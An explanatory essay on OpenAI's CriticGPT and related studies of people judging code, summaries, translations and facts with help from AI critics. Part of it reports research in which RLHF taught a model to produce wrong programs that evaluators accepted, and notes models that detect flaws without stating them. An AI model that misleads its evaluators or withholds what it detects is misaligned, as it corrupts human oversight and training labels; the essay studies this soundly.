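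Random disagreement pulls win rates toward 50%. Suppose that each labeler picks the better critique 85% of the time, which would produce roughly 75% agreement. If CriticGPT's critique is really better in 68% of pairs, labelers will choose it in

0.68 × 0.85 + 0.32 × 0.15 ≈ 63%

of them. So the true advantage on detected bugs could be a little larger than the published one. But this applies only to random errors. If most labelers are impressed by long or confident critiques, they will agree with each other more, and the win rate will be too high.

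The low agreement may also explain why critics trained without inserted bugs did so much worse, even on detected bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the noisier comparisons produced a worse reward model. However, GPT-4 did the grading in this experiment, with the same questions the labelers used. Leaving out the inserted bugs may also have removed more than half of the critique data, so it's hard to separate the effect of known bugs from the effect of more examples.

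In a cleaner comparison, the researchers trained a version of ChatGPT on part of its usual data, with settings and a training duration closer to CriticGPT's. On detected bugs, CriticGPT without search had higher precision and recall than this version. Critique data therefore seems to have been more useful for training a code critic than ordinary ChatGPT data.

### Bugs that fooled the discriminator

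Critics caught 54% of inserted bugs in cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, compared with 60% to 90% overall. The code that the discriminator misjudged was therefore probably harder for critics too.

In their earlier study, Saunders and colleagues generated pairs of answers and tested whether a discriminator or a set of critiques was better at picking the good one. The discriminator did better on summaries, and larger models did not close the gap, but critiques did better on six-digit addition.

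The CriticGPT test covered only the discriminator's worst failures, so it can't show how many bugs the discriminator detected but the critics missed. Such bugs would suggest that a critic was leaving out something the model could detect.

### Errors in "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, without its search procedure, on many answers from ChatGPT's training data that a labeler had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When a critique identified a problem, another labeler reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these reviews, the labeler reported that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate check, labelers re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques and gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time.

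It would be natural to conclude that the critic made labelers four times as good at finding errors. But the two groups of answers were different, and so was the information labelers had. At least three things could have contributed to the gap:

- **Selection.** The 24% applies only to answers that the critic had flagged. If it flagged bad answers more often than good ones, labelers would have found more problems in that group even without reading the critiques.
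- **Detection.** The critique may have pointed out a real problem that the labeler would otherwise have missed.
- **Persuasion.** The critique may have convinced the labeler that an acceptable answer was bad.

The paper doesn't report how often the critic flagged a "flawless" answer, and the total number of errors found depends heavily on this. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 answers at three invented flagging rates:

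| Share of answers flagged | Reviews with a critique | Problems reported at 24% | Problems reported by re-rating all 1,000 unaided, at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 24 | 60 |
| 25% | 250 | 60 | 60 |
| 80% | 800 | 192 | 60 |

If the critic flagged fewer than a quarter of the answers, labelers would report more problems in total by re-rating everything. Reviewing only the flagged answers would still save a lot of work, because labelers would report 24 problems per 100 reviews instead of 6. That is useful for a company deciding which training data to check again, even if selection accounts for the entire difference.

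Persuasion is more worrying because, as Saunders and colleagues warned, people might be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a good critique of a bad one. OpenAI acknowledged that hallucinated problems sometimes misled labelers, so some of the 24% are probably labeling errors, but we can't estimate how many from this result.

A better experiment would have other labelers re-rate the same flagged answers without seeing the critiques. If they reported problems in, say, 15% of cases, the rise from 6% to 15% would come from selection, and the rest of the gap from reading the critiques. Determining whether the critiques helped labelers find real problems or persuaded them of false ones would also require an independent way to establish which answers were wrong.

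The researchers found that when the reward model scored a critique highly, labelers were more likely to confirm a problem and less likely to report a hallucination. These scores would help OpenAI decide which answers to review first. The pattern is also what we would expect if many of the reported problems were real. But the reward model had learned from labelers' preferences, so it could also have been giving high scores to critiques that labelers find convincing.

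### Unknown errors and larger programs

Both main collections consist of bugs that somebody already knew about. A critic that caught all of them might still miss most of the errors that labelers overlook, and its score wouldn't reflect this. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem when they tested OpenAI's later code reviewer on issues that people had already identified. Such a test can't establish whether the reviewer is right when it reports something new.

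One way around this is to find the errors with automated tests. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a model write short Python functions and ran two sets of tests on them, one visible to the model and one hidden. A function that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones counted as defective, whether or not any person had noticed the error. A GPT-5.6 model caught 10.7% of the 110 defective functions when it reviewed each one once. When Dong counted a function as caught if any of eight reviews flagged it, the figure rose to 30%, but the reviews also flagged 16% of the correct functions.

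These numbers are far lower than CriticGPT's catch rates on inserted bugs, although the model was much newer. But the visible tests had already removed the more obvious bugs, and some of the remaining "defects" were questionable. Reviewers from three groups of models never flagged 57 of the functions. In 44 of those cases, two models acting as raters judged that the written instructions didn't settle what the function should do. Hidden tests can reveal unnoticed errors, but a reviewer can also be marked wrong for failing to guess what the test's author wanted.

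McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT only on short pieces of code, and it could not look through the other files in a project. They did not investigate bugs spread across many lines, which are harder to quote and explain in a single comment. For example, one file might store a time in seconds while another reads it as milliseconds. Each file could look correct by itself, so a critic that saw only one would have no faulty line to quote.

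*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this harder setting with 1,000 proposed changes to real Python projects. The changes affected more than six files on average, and reviewing systems could use the whole project as context. The best combination of tool and model, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 23% of the issues on the researchers' list, and only 17% of its comments matched a listed issue. Newer models would probably do better. The 17% figure may also be too low, because the list came mainly from human reviewers' comments, and a correct comment about something those reviewers had missed counted as false.

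In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 2,269 review tasks in which programmers revised their code in response to comments. Models performed worse as the rounds increased, and sometimes confused new problems with ones the programmer had already fixed. They were also more likely to miss complex or inconspicuous defects.

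## What people working with the critic caught, invented and missed

With CriticGPT's help, labelers wrote much more comprehensive critiques than they did alone, but they also reported more problems that didn't exist, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself. The assisted labelers still missed errors, and their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. In a separate test with harder programs, critiques from an early critic did not significantly help labelers tell correct code from incorrect code.

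### Starting from the critic's draft

For the team experiments, McAleese and colleagues pre-filled the labeler's form with CriticGPT's critique. The labeler could keep, reword or delete each comment and add new ones. Other labelers then rated the resulting critiques blind, as they had rated CriticGPT's own.

Labelers often kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged and often deleted others. They less often reworded comments or added their own.

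A team is therefore better placed to correct the critic's false alarms than its omissions. The labeler has to decide what to do with a false comment because it appears on the form, but will find a bug the critic overlooked only by reading the code as carefully as if there were no critique. People may not do this. In another experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers mostly looked at the places an automated review had pointed out.

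Labelers can also delete comments that are correct. Maja Trębacz, who ran the team experiments and later worked on OpenAI's code reviewer, said in a talk that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge a comment on code they didn't maintain. Several times, she first thought a comment on her own code was wrong and discovered only after an hour of close work that it was right. CriticGPT's labelers, who were reviewing code they hadn't written, spent a median of about fifty minutes on a whole critique.

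### What labelers had to sort out

The paper's samples give an idea of what this editing involves. They show CriticGPT's unedited comments on three answers to security tasks, the "/safedir" function and two pairs of encryption functions:

| CriticGPT's comment | Is it right? | A sensible edit |
|---|---|---|
| "/safedir": the `startswith()` check is insecure | yes | keep |
| "/safedir": the function opens files only for reading | true, but the task doesn't mention writing | delete |
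| "/safedir": printed error messages could expose sensitive details | possible, but minor in most programs | tone down |
| Encryption, first answer: the code imports its library under the wrong name | probably not | delete |
| Encryption, first answer: the code discards the tag that reveals tampering | yes | keep |
| Encryption, second answer: the code doesn't handle messages that aren't strings | true, but the task specifies a string | delete |
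| Encryption, second answer: decryption returns raw bytes instead of text | yes | keep |

Most of these verdicts are a matter of interpretation. McAleese and colleagues confirm that the `startswith()` comment points out a real security error and that the rest of that critique overstates the severity of other issues. They don't say which comment on the first encryption answer is the hallucination.

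The comment about the import is hard to reject because part of it is true. The code imports PyCryptodome, a Python encryption library, under the name `Crypto`. CriticGPT's comment calls `Cryptodome` the "preferred" name and warns of a clash with PyCrypto, an outdated and insecure library. The two libraries can clash if a programmer installs both. But `Crypto` is the normal name for the standard PyCryptodome package, and `Cryptodome` belongs to a separate version of it. A labeler who looked this up quickly would find the warning about the clash and might conclude that the whole comment was correct.

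The comment about error messages needs a different edit. Printing the details of an error could help an attacker if the function runs on a public website, but matters little in a script run on someone's own computer. The labeler could delete the comment, or rewrite it to say that the function prints a message and returns nothing when it fails, which may confuse the program that called it. Rewriting would be more useful, but it takes more work, and labelers did it less often than they kept or deleted comments. Labelers may therefore be more likely to leave a comment unchanged if it overstates a real issue than if it is plainly false.

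A hallucination like the one about the import could cause the kind of labeling mistake that OpenAI acknowledged. A labeler who believed it would mark the answer down for a correct line of code, and might then choose a worse answer whose real flaw was less obvious. OpenAI didn't say how often such mistakes happened.

### Results for people, the critic and both together

The published team results are for code with detected bugs, the ones that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's answers. The paper shows comprehensiveness and false claims only in charts, so the table gives their order:

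| | People alone | CriticGPT alone | People with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against people alone | – | 62.8% | 60.4% |
| 69% interval | – | 60.5–65.1% | 58.0–62.8% |
| Approximate 95% interval | – | 58–67% | 56–65% |
| Comprehensiveness | lowest | much higher | no higher than CriticGPT alone |
| Hallucinated bugs and nitpicks | fewest | most | in between |

Adding a person didn't make the critic's critiques more comprehensive, even though labelers sometimes added comments. They also deleted some, which may have cancelled out the additions. As a hypothetical example, suppose the critic catches 70 of 100 bugs. If labelers add 4 that it missed but delete 4 correct comments because they can't confirm them, the team also catches 70. The paper doesn't separate the two effects, and the result would be the same if labelers neither added nor deleted anything important.

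Either way, the teams didn't get the full benefit of two reviewers. If an unaided labeler would find even a quarter of the bugs that the critic misses, combining two separate reviews would raise the total in this example from 70 to about 77. To try this, labelers could write their own list before seeing the critic's. That would take longer, and the bugs a critic misses may be ones that people also tend to miss.

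The results for false claims are clearer. Labelers working with CriticGPT submitted more hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than labelers working alone, so the critic introduced errors that many of them wouldn't have made. They also submitted fewer than the critic produced on its own, so they must have removed some. The chart probably understates how many, because raters recorded only whether a critique contained at least one fake problem. Suppose every critique has two fake problems, and labelers delete each one independently with a probability of 60%. On average they would remove 60% of the fake problems, but 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the critiques would still contain at least one, so the share of critiques with a fake problem would fall by only 36%.

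A false comment in a critique doesn't necessarily make the label wrong. Labelers may have left in a doubtful comment because it seemed harmless or would have taken too long to check, without lowering their opinion of the code. So the rate of false claims shows that people left CriticGPT's errors in critiques, but not how often those errors changed a rating that OpenAI would use for training.

In the overall ratings, the teams' win rate against unaided people was 2.4 percentage points lower than the critic's, which is surprising if teams were about as comprehensive as the critic and made fewer false claims. The gap is about one standard error of either figure, so it could easily be due to chance. Raters may also have given little weight to false claims or failed to notice them. In that case, the labelers' deletions would have made the critiques more accurate without improving their ratings.

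### What "60%" means

OpenAI began its announcement by claiming that people who reviewed code with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time." Some news reports misstated this as a 60% improvement. The heise online article *CriticGPT* reported that people who coded with both ChatGPT and CriticGPT "perform 60 percent better" than those who used only ChatGPT. D'Cruze (2024), in *OpenAI introduces CriticGPT, an AI tool that helps coders identify bugs*, wrote that the tool "improved code review outcomes by 60%", though the article later explained the figure correctly.

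The 60% figure comes from comparisons in which another labeler rated two critiques of the same code, one by a person working with CriticGPT and one by an unaided person. The team's critique won about 60% of the time. If CriticGPT had made no difference, it would have won about 50%. A 60% improvement would be much larger. For example, if unaided people found 50 of 100 bugs, people with the critic would have to find 80.

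A win rate of 60.4% doesn't even mean that the critic helped on most tasks. Suppose it made the critique clearly better on 21% of tasks and made no difference on the rest, where raters chose more or less at random. The team would win

0.21 + 0.79 × 0.5 ≈ 60.5%

of the comparisons. A small improvement on nearly every task could produce the same figure, and so could a large improvement on many tasks that harmful false comments partly canceled.

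The win rate also doesn't measure the accuracy of labels. In ordinary RLHF, a label is accurate if the labeler picks the better of two answers. In the team experiment, the labeler wrote a critique of one answer, and another person judged the critique. Better critiques probably lead to better choices between answers, but a labeler might already know which answer is better, or might choose wrongly after reading a long and mostly correct critique.

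The choice of code may have made CriticGPT look less useful than it would be in practice. People had already caught every bug in this collection, so unaided labelers had a good chance of catching them again. The critic could help more with bugs that people usually overlook, but only if it can find those bugs and labelers believe it.

D'Cruze also wrote that teams "identified fewer false positives compared to those working alone". That is true only compared with the critic working alone, since people working alone made the fewest false claims. A company that adds a critic to its labeling should therefore expect its labelers to catch more real problems but also make more false claims.

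### The tradeoff between thoroughness and false claims

McAleese and colleagues plotted the comprehensiveness of different versions of the critic against their spurious claims. They produced a curve by changing the length setting of CriticGPT's search procedure. Along this curve, longer critiques caught more bugs but also made more false claims.

CriticGPT alone would have had to make more spurious claims to be as comprehensive as the human-critic teams, and it would have been less comprehensive at the teams' rate of spurious claims. This explains two statements in the paper that seem to conflict. The introduction says that teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than the "model-only frontier", while a chart caption says that teams did not increase comprehensiveness. The caption compares teams with CriticGPT at its usual length, whereas the introduction compares them with what the critic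 could achieve at an equally low rate of spurious claims.

Teams can get beyond the curve because labelers have information that the search procedure lacks. The search shortens a critique using only the reward model's score, which depends on how convincing a comment looks to a model. A labeler can run the code, read the manual and see whether the comment is true. Here is an invented example, in which the critic has made 400 comments on 100 programs, and there are four ways to handle them:

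| Method | Real problems left | False claims left | Share of comments that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 400 comments | 240 | 160 | 60% |
| Delete 120 at random | 168 | 112 | 60% |
| Use a shorter search setting, giving 120 fewer | 190 | 90 | 68% |
| Have labelers check the comments and delete 120 | 216 | 64 | 77% |

The three shorter lists each have 280 comments, but the labelers' list has the most real problems and the fewest false claims. If labelers had deleted comments at random or because of their wording, teams would probably have been on or below the curve. Their position above it is good evidence that labelers were making informed decisions.

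The raters came from the same pool as the labelers who did the editing, which weakens this evidence. Suppose CriticGPT makes a correct but obscure comment about a library. A labeler who doesn't know the library deletes it, and a rater who doesn't know it either would have marked it as a fake problem, so the deletion counts as an improvement. Raters had a description of the known bug, which helps them avoid this mistake for that bug but not for any others in the code.

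McAleese and colleagues judged it too expensive to find the best point on the curve for training, because each setting would have needed its own data collection and RLHF run. The best critique length for a human-critic team probably also differs from the best length for a critic alone. Labelers deleted comments much more readily than they added them, which favors giving them a long list to cut down. But every extra comment takes time to check, and a labeler short of time may start keeping comments that merely sound right.

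OpenAI's later code reviewer has the same kind of tradeoff. Trębacz and colleagues adjusted the balance with written instructions, which ranged from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible. They also improved both precision and recall by using a newer model with access to the whole project. Adding a person is therefore only one way to improve on a critic's tradeoff, and a better critic may leave the person less to correct.

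### Choosing between two competition programs

The team experiment relied on people's opinions of critiques. McAleese and colleagues also tried a more direct test, in which labelers had to pick the correct program from a pair and an automated test suite determined the right answer. The results were "broadly negative". The procedure went roughly like this:

1. The researchers took programming-contest problems similar to those in DeepMind's Code Contests dataset, where a test suite decides whether a solution passes.
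2. They sampled ChatGPT's solutions many times, until they had both a passing and a failing solution to a problem.
3. An early critic the size of GPT-4 wrote one critique of each solution.
4. A labeler from the usual pool had 20 minutes to decide which solution was correct, without running any code.
5. The researchers compared accuracy with and without critiques, on problems of different difficulty.

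Labelers became much less accurate as the problems got harder, so there was plenty of room for a critic to help. Those who saw critiques did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This result deserves at least as much weight as the 60.4% win rate. Choosing the better of two answers is what labelers do in RLHF, and this was the paper's only experiment that checked their choices against something other than another person's judgment. Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI by then, called the accuracy experiment "the real test" of the project in a July 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He described the verdict as a resounding "maybe" and acknowledged that the small advantage might all be noise.

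"Negative" and "maybe" are compatible, because a small benefit would have been very hard to detect. Suppose that unaided labelers choose correctly 65% of the time, and that the critic points out the decisive flaw in 10% of pairs. Even if labelers always recognized that the critic was right, their accuracy would rise by only

0.10 × 0.35 = 3.5 percentage points

because they would have chosen correctly in most of those pairs anyway. A study would need about 2,800 judgments with critiques and another 2,800 without to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If every judgment took the full 20 minutes, that would be almost 1,900 hours of work. So the experiment gives no good evidence that critiques helped, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit. It does make a large one less plausible for this critic on these problems.

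McAleese and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference in computing effort. Finding a correct solution to a hard problem took many samples, while the critic wrote only one critique per solution. For example, if ChatGPT solves a problem once in 200 attempts, the researchers need about 200 samples to get a passing solution. A critic built from the same model gets one attempt to work out why another solution fails, though it almost certainly couldn't solve the problem itself in one attempt. The researchers report that their critics couldn't find the resulting bugs.

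Two other features of the test may have made the critiques less useful. Labelers received critiques of both programs, so they might have had to compare a real bug in one with a false complaint about the other. They also couldn't run the code. This rule kept them from solving the task by testing both programs, but it also removed the easiest way to check a critic's claim. If a comment claims that a program fails when two input numbers are equal, a labeler can normally try such an input. Here the labeler had to trace the calculation by hand, and contest solutions can be long and intricate.

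The two experiments differ in so many ways that neither result cancels the other:

| | Team experiment | Competition experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler's task | critique one answer | pick the passing solution from two |
| Code | ordinary ChatGPT answers with detected bugs | solutions to hard contest problems |
| Critic | CriticGPT with search | early critic without search |
| Running code | allowed | not allowed |
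| Time | median of about 50 minutes per critique | limit of 20 minutes |
| Who decided what was right | other labelers | a test suite |
| Result | raters preferred assisted critiques 60.4% of the time | no significant gain in accuracy |

The team results are more relevant to short, everyday code, where a labeler can often confirm a bug quickly once someone points it out, as with the "/safedir" function. The competition results are a warning about harder tasks, where the critic may miss the flaw and the labeler may be unable to confirm it. OpenAI cautioned in its announcement that even an expert with a model's help may be unable to evaluate an extremely complex answer correctly.

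The experiment leaves open whether a stronger critic would have helped. McAleese and colleagues published no results for the finished CriticGPT on this task, and they didn't substantially investigate giving a critic more computing power. They expected the setting to become more informative as critics improved, and Leike suggested repeating the test with a better model.

Evidence from OpenAI's later reviewer makes the computing problem look less fundamental. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught a large share of known serious issues with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, but its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code as they gave it less computation. An earlier reviewer had already found these issues and people had confirmed them, so they were probably easier to catch than the bugs in the contest solutions. The study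 measured what the reviewer found by itself, not whether people who read its comments made more accurate choices.

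## Other experiments on people who judge with machine advice

In code review and several other kinds of work, people who start from a model's suggestions tend to keep them. This improved their judgments in some experiments, but in others it only moved them closer to the model's. The result seems to depend on how good the suggestions were and whether people kept checking after reading them.

### Finding flaws in summaries

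OpenAI ran its first large test of model-written critiques two years before CriticGPT. Saunders and colleagues gave labelers a passage and a summary of one topic in it, such as a story's setting, and asked them to write as many different criticisms of the summary as they could. Some labelers also saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could copy with one click and then edit.

This critic was weaker than CriticGPT. It had learned by imitating human critiques, without reinforcement learning, and labelers rated its critiques as less helpful than human ones. Labelers who saw its critiques still reported about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but labelers also found more major and critical ones.

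Assisted labelers copied many of their critiques from the model. For every 100 flaws that unassisted labelers found, assisted labelers reported roughly 150, of which about 100 came from the model and 50 were their own. They may have searched less carefully once they had the model's list, or the list may have already covered the flaws they would have noticed first. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied.

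Labelers with critiques also gave lower ratings. Unassisted labelers criticized 54% of model-written summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while assisted labelers criticized 78% and gave 4.9. This could mean that the assisted labelers noticed more real flaws or that the critiques simply made them harsher.

To separate these explanations, the researchers used summaries that labelers had deliberately made misleading. The writer of each one recorded its hidden flaw, as CriticGPT's labelers later did with inserted bugs, and then judged other people's criticisms of it:

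| Deliberately misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers found the hidden flaw | 27% of the time | 45% of the time |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated from the two rows above) | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The 18-point gain in finding the hidden flaw is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is good evidence that critiques can help people find errors that someone has tried to hide. But labelers still missed more than half of these flaws. They also made more invalid criticisms because they wrote more criticisms overall, though the share that were invalid barely changed.

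In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that summaries are not a hard test, since people need only about ten minutes to evaluate one. They also asked people to list flaws, whereas labelers in RLHF choose between answers. They had first tried a comparison task but found it more difficult to work with. Labelers did choose between answers in CriticGPT's later competition experiment, which found no significant gain.

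### Flaws that a model notices but doesn't state

A critic can only help a labeler with flaws it describes. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at detecting flaws in summaries than at describing them.

If a model marks 80 of 100 bad summaries as flawed but writes valid critiques of only 60, the labeler gets no usable explanation for at least 20 summaries in which the model can detect a problem. OpenAI considered this gap especially important for supervising models that might hide information from people.

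If labelers saw only the discriminator's prediction that a summary is probably flawed, they wouldn't know where to look, and those who couldn't find the flaw would have to either trust the model or ignore it. The gap between detecting flaws and describing them also limits what experiments like this one can show. If assisted labelers miss a flaw, the critic may have been unable to detect it or may have detected it without describing it. More training in writing critiques would help only in the second case.

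### Answers that training makes convincing

The writers of the misleading summaries meant to deceive people. RLHF could produce similar errors without anyone intending it, because training rewards whatever labelers approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small language models, one for programming and one for questions about long stories. People judged answers produced before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

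On the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot study, evaluators used an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers approximated a hurried labeler by training the model with a reward for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

After the model was trained, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, although the programs were hardly any more likely to be correct. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the students accepted 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. Some of the later programs passed every test a student wrote but failed the benchmark's full test suite. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow.

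The story results looked even worse, with acceptance of wrong answers rising from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with this part of the study (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts). The training code had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

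*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports that RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72% when both models received the full story and a newer language model was used. The test covered only one of the two reward models and wasn't repeated with people. In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the missing text as realistic because hurried people can't check long articles either. That is true of some labeling, but a model that can't see the story has no way to learn the right answer, so Wen and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about training in which honest answers are available.

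The programming result seems more relevant to CriticGPT, though it has weaknesses too. The training code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense code. With ten students, the increase in errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Wen and colleagues gave nobody a critic, so their study can't establish that one would have helped. But it suggests that a useful critic would have to recommend tests people don't usually run, because the usual ones will add very little if training has removed the errors they catch. In the "/safedir" example, the labeler needed somebody to suggest testing the sibling directory, and checking `/etc/passwd` again wouldn't have helped.

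### Code reviewers who stopped looking

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* reports an experiment more similar to CriticGPT's team experiment. The researchers inserted 48 issues into 12 short Java and Python programs and had 29 developers review them under three conditions. In the first, developers started with nothing. In the second, they started with a review by ChatGPT that they could edit. In the third, to imitate a perfect tool, the researchers wrote a review listing every inserted issue, had ChatGPT reword it, and presented it as machine-written. They analyzed 24 reviews from each condition.

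| Developer starts with | Inserted issues in the final review | All issues reported, on average | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | median of 50% | 7.7 | 42 minutes |
| ChatGPT's review | median of 50% | 11.8 | 56 minutes |
| A review listing every inserted issue | usually all of them | 9.6 | 57 minutes |

Developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised. The additional issues tended to be minor, so the reviews got longer without covering more of the serious problems. The assisted reviews also seemed to take longer, but the differences were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in developers' confidence.

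ChatGPT's reviews mentioned 42% of the inserted issues on average. If developers had searched just as well as those working alone, and had missed different issues from ChatGPT, the combined reviews should have contained about

1 − 0.58 × 0.50 = 71%

of them. The actual figure was 50%. Some of the shortfall is probably because developers and ChatGPT overlooked the same difficult issues. But unaided developers also commented on a wider range of code, 484 different lines compared with 371 for those who began with ChatGPT's review, which suggests that ChatGPT's comments narrowed the search.

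The perfect review helps distinguish teams that reject correct advice from teams that fail to add what the advice missed. Developers readily accepted correct comments but mostly failed to make up for what ChatGPT had left out. The labelers who worked with CriticGPT may have done the same, since their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own.

This experiment was small, and its finding of "no difference" is imprecise. In the researchers' statistical model, ChatGPT's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding an inserted issue, but the standard error was 0.35 on the log-odds scale. The 95% interval therefore runs from about half to twice the odds without the review. For an issue that developers would find half the time unaided, that interval corresponds to a 33% to 67% chance of finding it with the review.

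Results were better for translation. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had software highlight possible errors. Annotators then corrected the highlights and scored the translation. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, quality stayed the same, and the researchers found little bias toward the software's opinion. They had set the software to favor recall, so it left fewer errors for people to find and presumably more false ones to reject. That may suit people better, since CriticGPT's labelers deleted comments more readily than they added them.

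### When there is no right answer to check

Many labeling tasks involve interpretation, and a labeler can't settle them by running a test. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied such a task with 410 online workers, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick favorable results afterwards.

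The workers read quotations from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination. For each one they chose from 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" or "Basing decisions on data". Five people annotated each of the 200 quotations, and a label counted if at least three chose it. A control group worked alone. Other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, as a plain list, as a list that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the form. Another group saw a list from Llama 3.1, an open-weight model.

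| New York conversations | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66–91 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score against the human labels (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama's score against the human labels (F1) | 0.44 | 0.79 |

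The suggestions didn't save time, although the researchers had expected them to. The assisted groups also answered an extra question about whether the suggestions helped, which may explain why they took longer. They reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but did no better on the questions that tested that understanding. Across all the groups, about 12% of answers to those questions were wrong. A smaller repeat of the experiment with conversations from Boston again produced higher confidence and no time savings.

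F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The rise from 0.47 to 0.79, which would normally mean a much better model, came only from changing the human labels used to grade the models' answers. The answers themselves were exactly the same. Each model got the higher score on labels from people who had seen its own suggestions. A company could similarly overestimate a critic's accuracy if it measured the critic against bug reports that labelers had written with the critic's help.

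Some of the suggested labels may have been better than the ones people chose alone, but the task has no independent answer key to check this against. Still, the change was large enough to affect a study's conclusions. Unassisted workers applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotations, while workers who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19.

The higher agreement is also misleading. Shared suggestions tend to raise agreement between annotators, which researchers often take as a sign that labels are reliable, but they can also lead annotators to make the same mistake. Companies often ask several people to label the same item so that individual mistakes cancel out. If each of five labelers independently has a 20% chance of making a certain mistake, a majority will make it about 6% of the time. If all five see the same wrong suggestion and each independently has a 60% chance of accepting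 it, a majority will make the mistake about 68% of the time.

Schroeder and colleagues point out that specialists might resist suggestions better than the online workers did. They also used a deliberately ambiguous task. Their results are probably a poor guide to how a programmer treats a claim about `startswith()`, but a better guide to ratings of code readability or the severity of a flaw.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

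A critique normally combines a conclusion with reasons for it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed people different parts of a model's output to find out which ones help. They used 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's Gemini models. High-quality raters had already judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate. A fact-checking model searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

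The model was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual online raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the model got 60.5% and a majority vote of the raters got 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those 280 and the model's verdicts for the rest raised total accuracy to 89.3%, without the raters seeing the model's advice.

The researchers then divided raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each, to compare forms of advice. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the results included:

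| What raters saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the model's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | significantly lower than with nothing |
| Two complete arguments for opposite verdicts | no significant change | no significant change |

Search results and quotations were the only form of advice that significantly improved accuracy overall. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the model was right but misled people when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Raters had the same quotations in both cases and could have used them to check the model's conclusion, but many apparently stopped checking once they were given one.

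*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports similar copying on 122 questions that a model was unsure about. People who saw the model's two leading answers were 17.4 percentage points more accurate than unaided people when the model was right, with no significant difference when it was wrong. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% when it was incorrect, so they could tell good suggestions from bad ones, but not very well.

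Jain and colleagues later collected more ratings with search results and quotations. Combining these with the model's confident verdicts raised total accuracy to 91.3%, 2 points higher than with unassisted ratings. The advice may not account for the whole gain, because the unassisted ratings came from an earlier round and the pool of raters had gained practice since then. In a later round, individual unassisted raters got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%. The ten-group comparison is less prone to this problem because all the groups worked during the same period.

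### Why some teams gain and others copy

People seem to have a better chance of judging machine advice well when they can check it. Labelers could compare a critique with the passage, and annotators could compare a highlighted translation error with the original, but workers choosing themes had nothing similar to check against. Being able to check is not enough, however, since the code reviewers could run the programs and still found no more of the inserted issues.

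The benefit also depends on what the model finds. A team can gain by simply copying a tool that finds things people miss, as the reviewers with the perfect list did. If the tool finds fewer problems than a person would, copying it helps only if the person also keeps searching. The instructions may have made a difference, because Saunders and colleagues told labelers to take enough time to list every possible criticism at least 90% of the time, whereas the code reviewers only had to submit a review.

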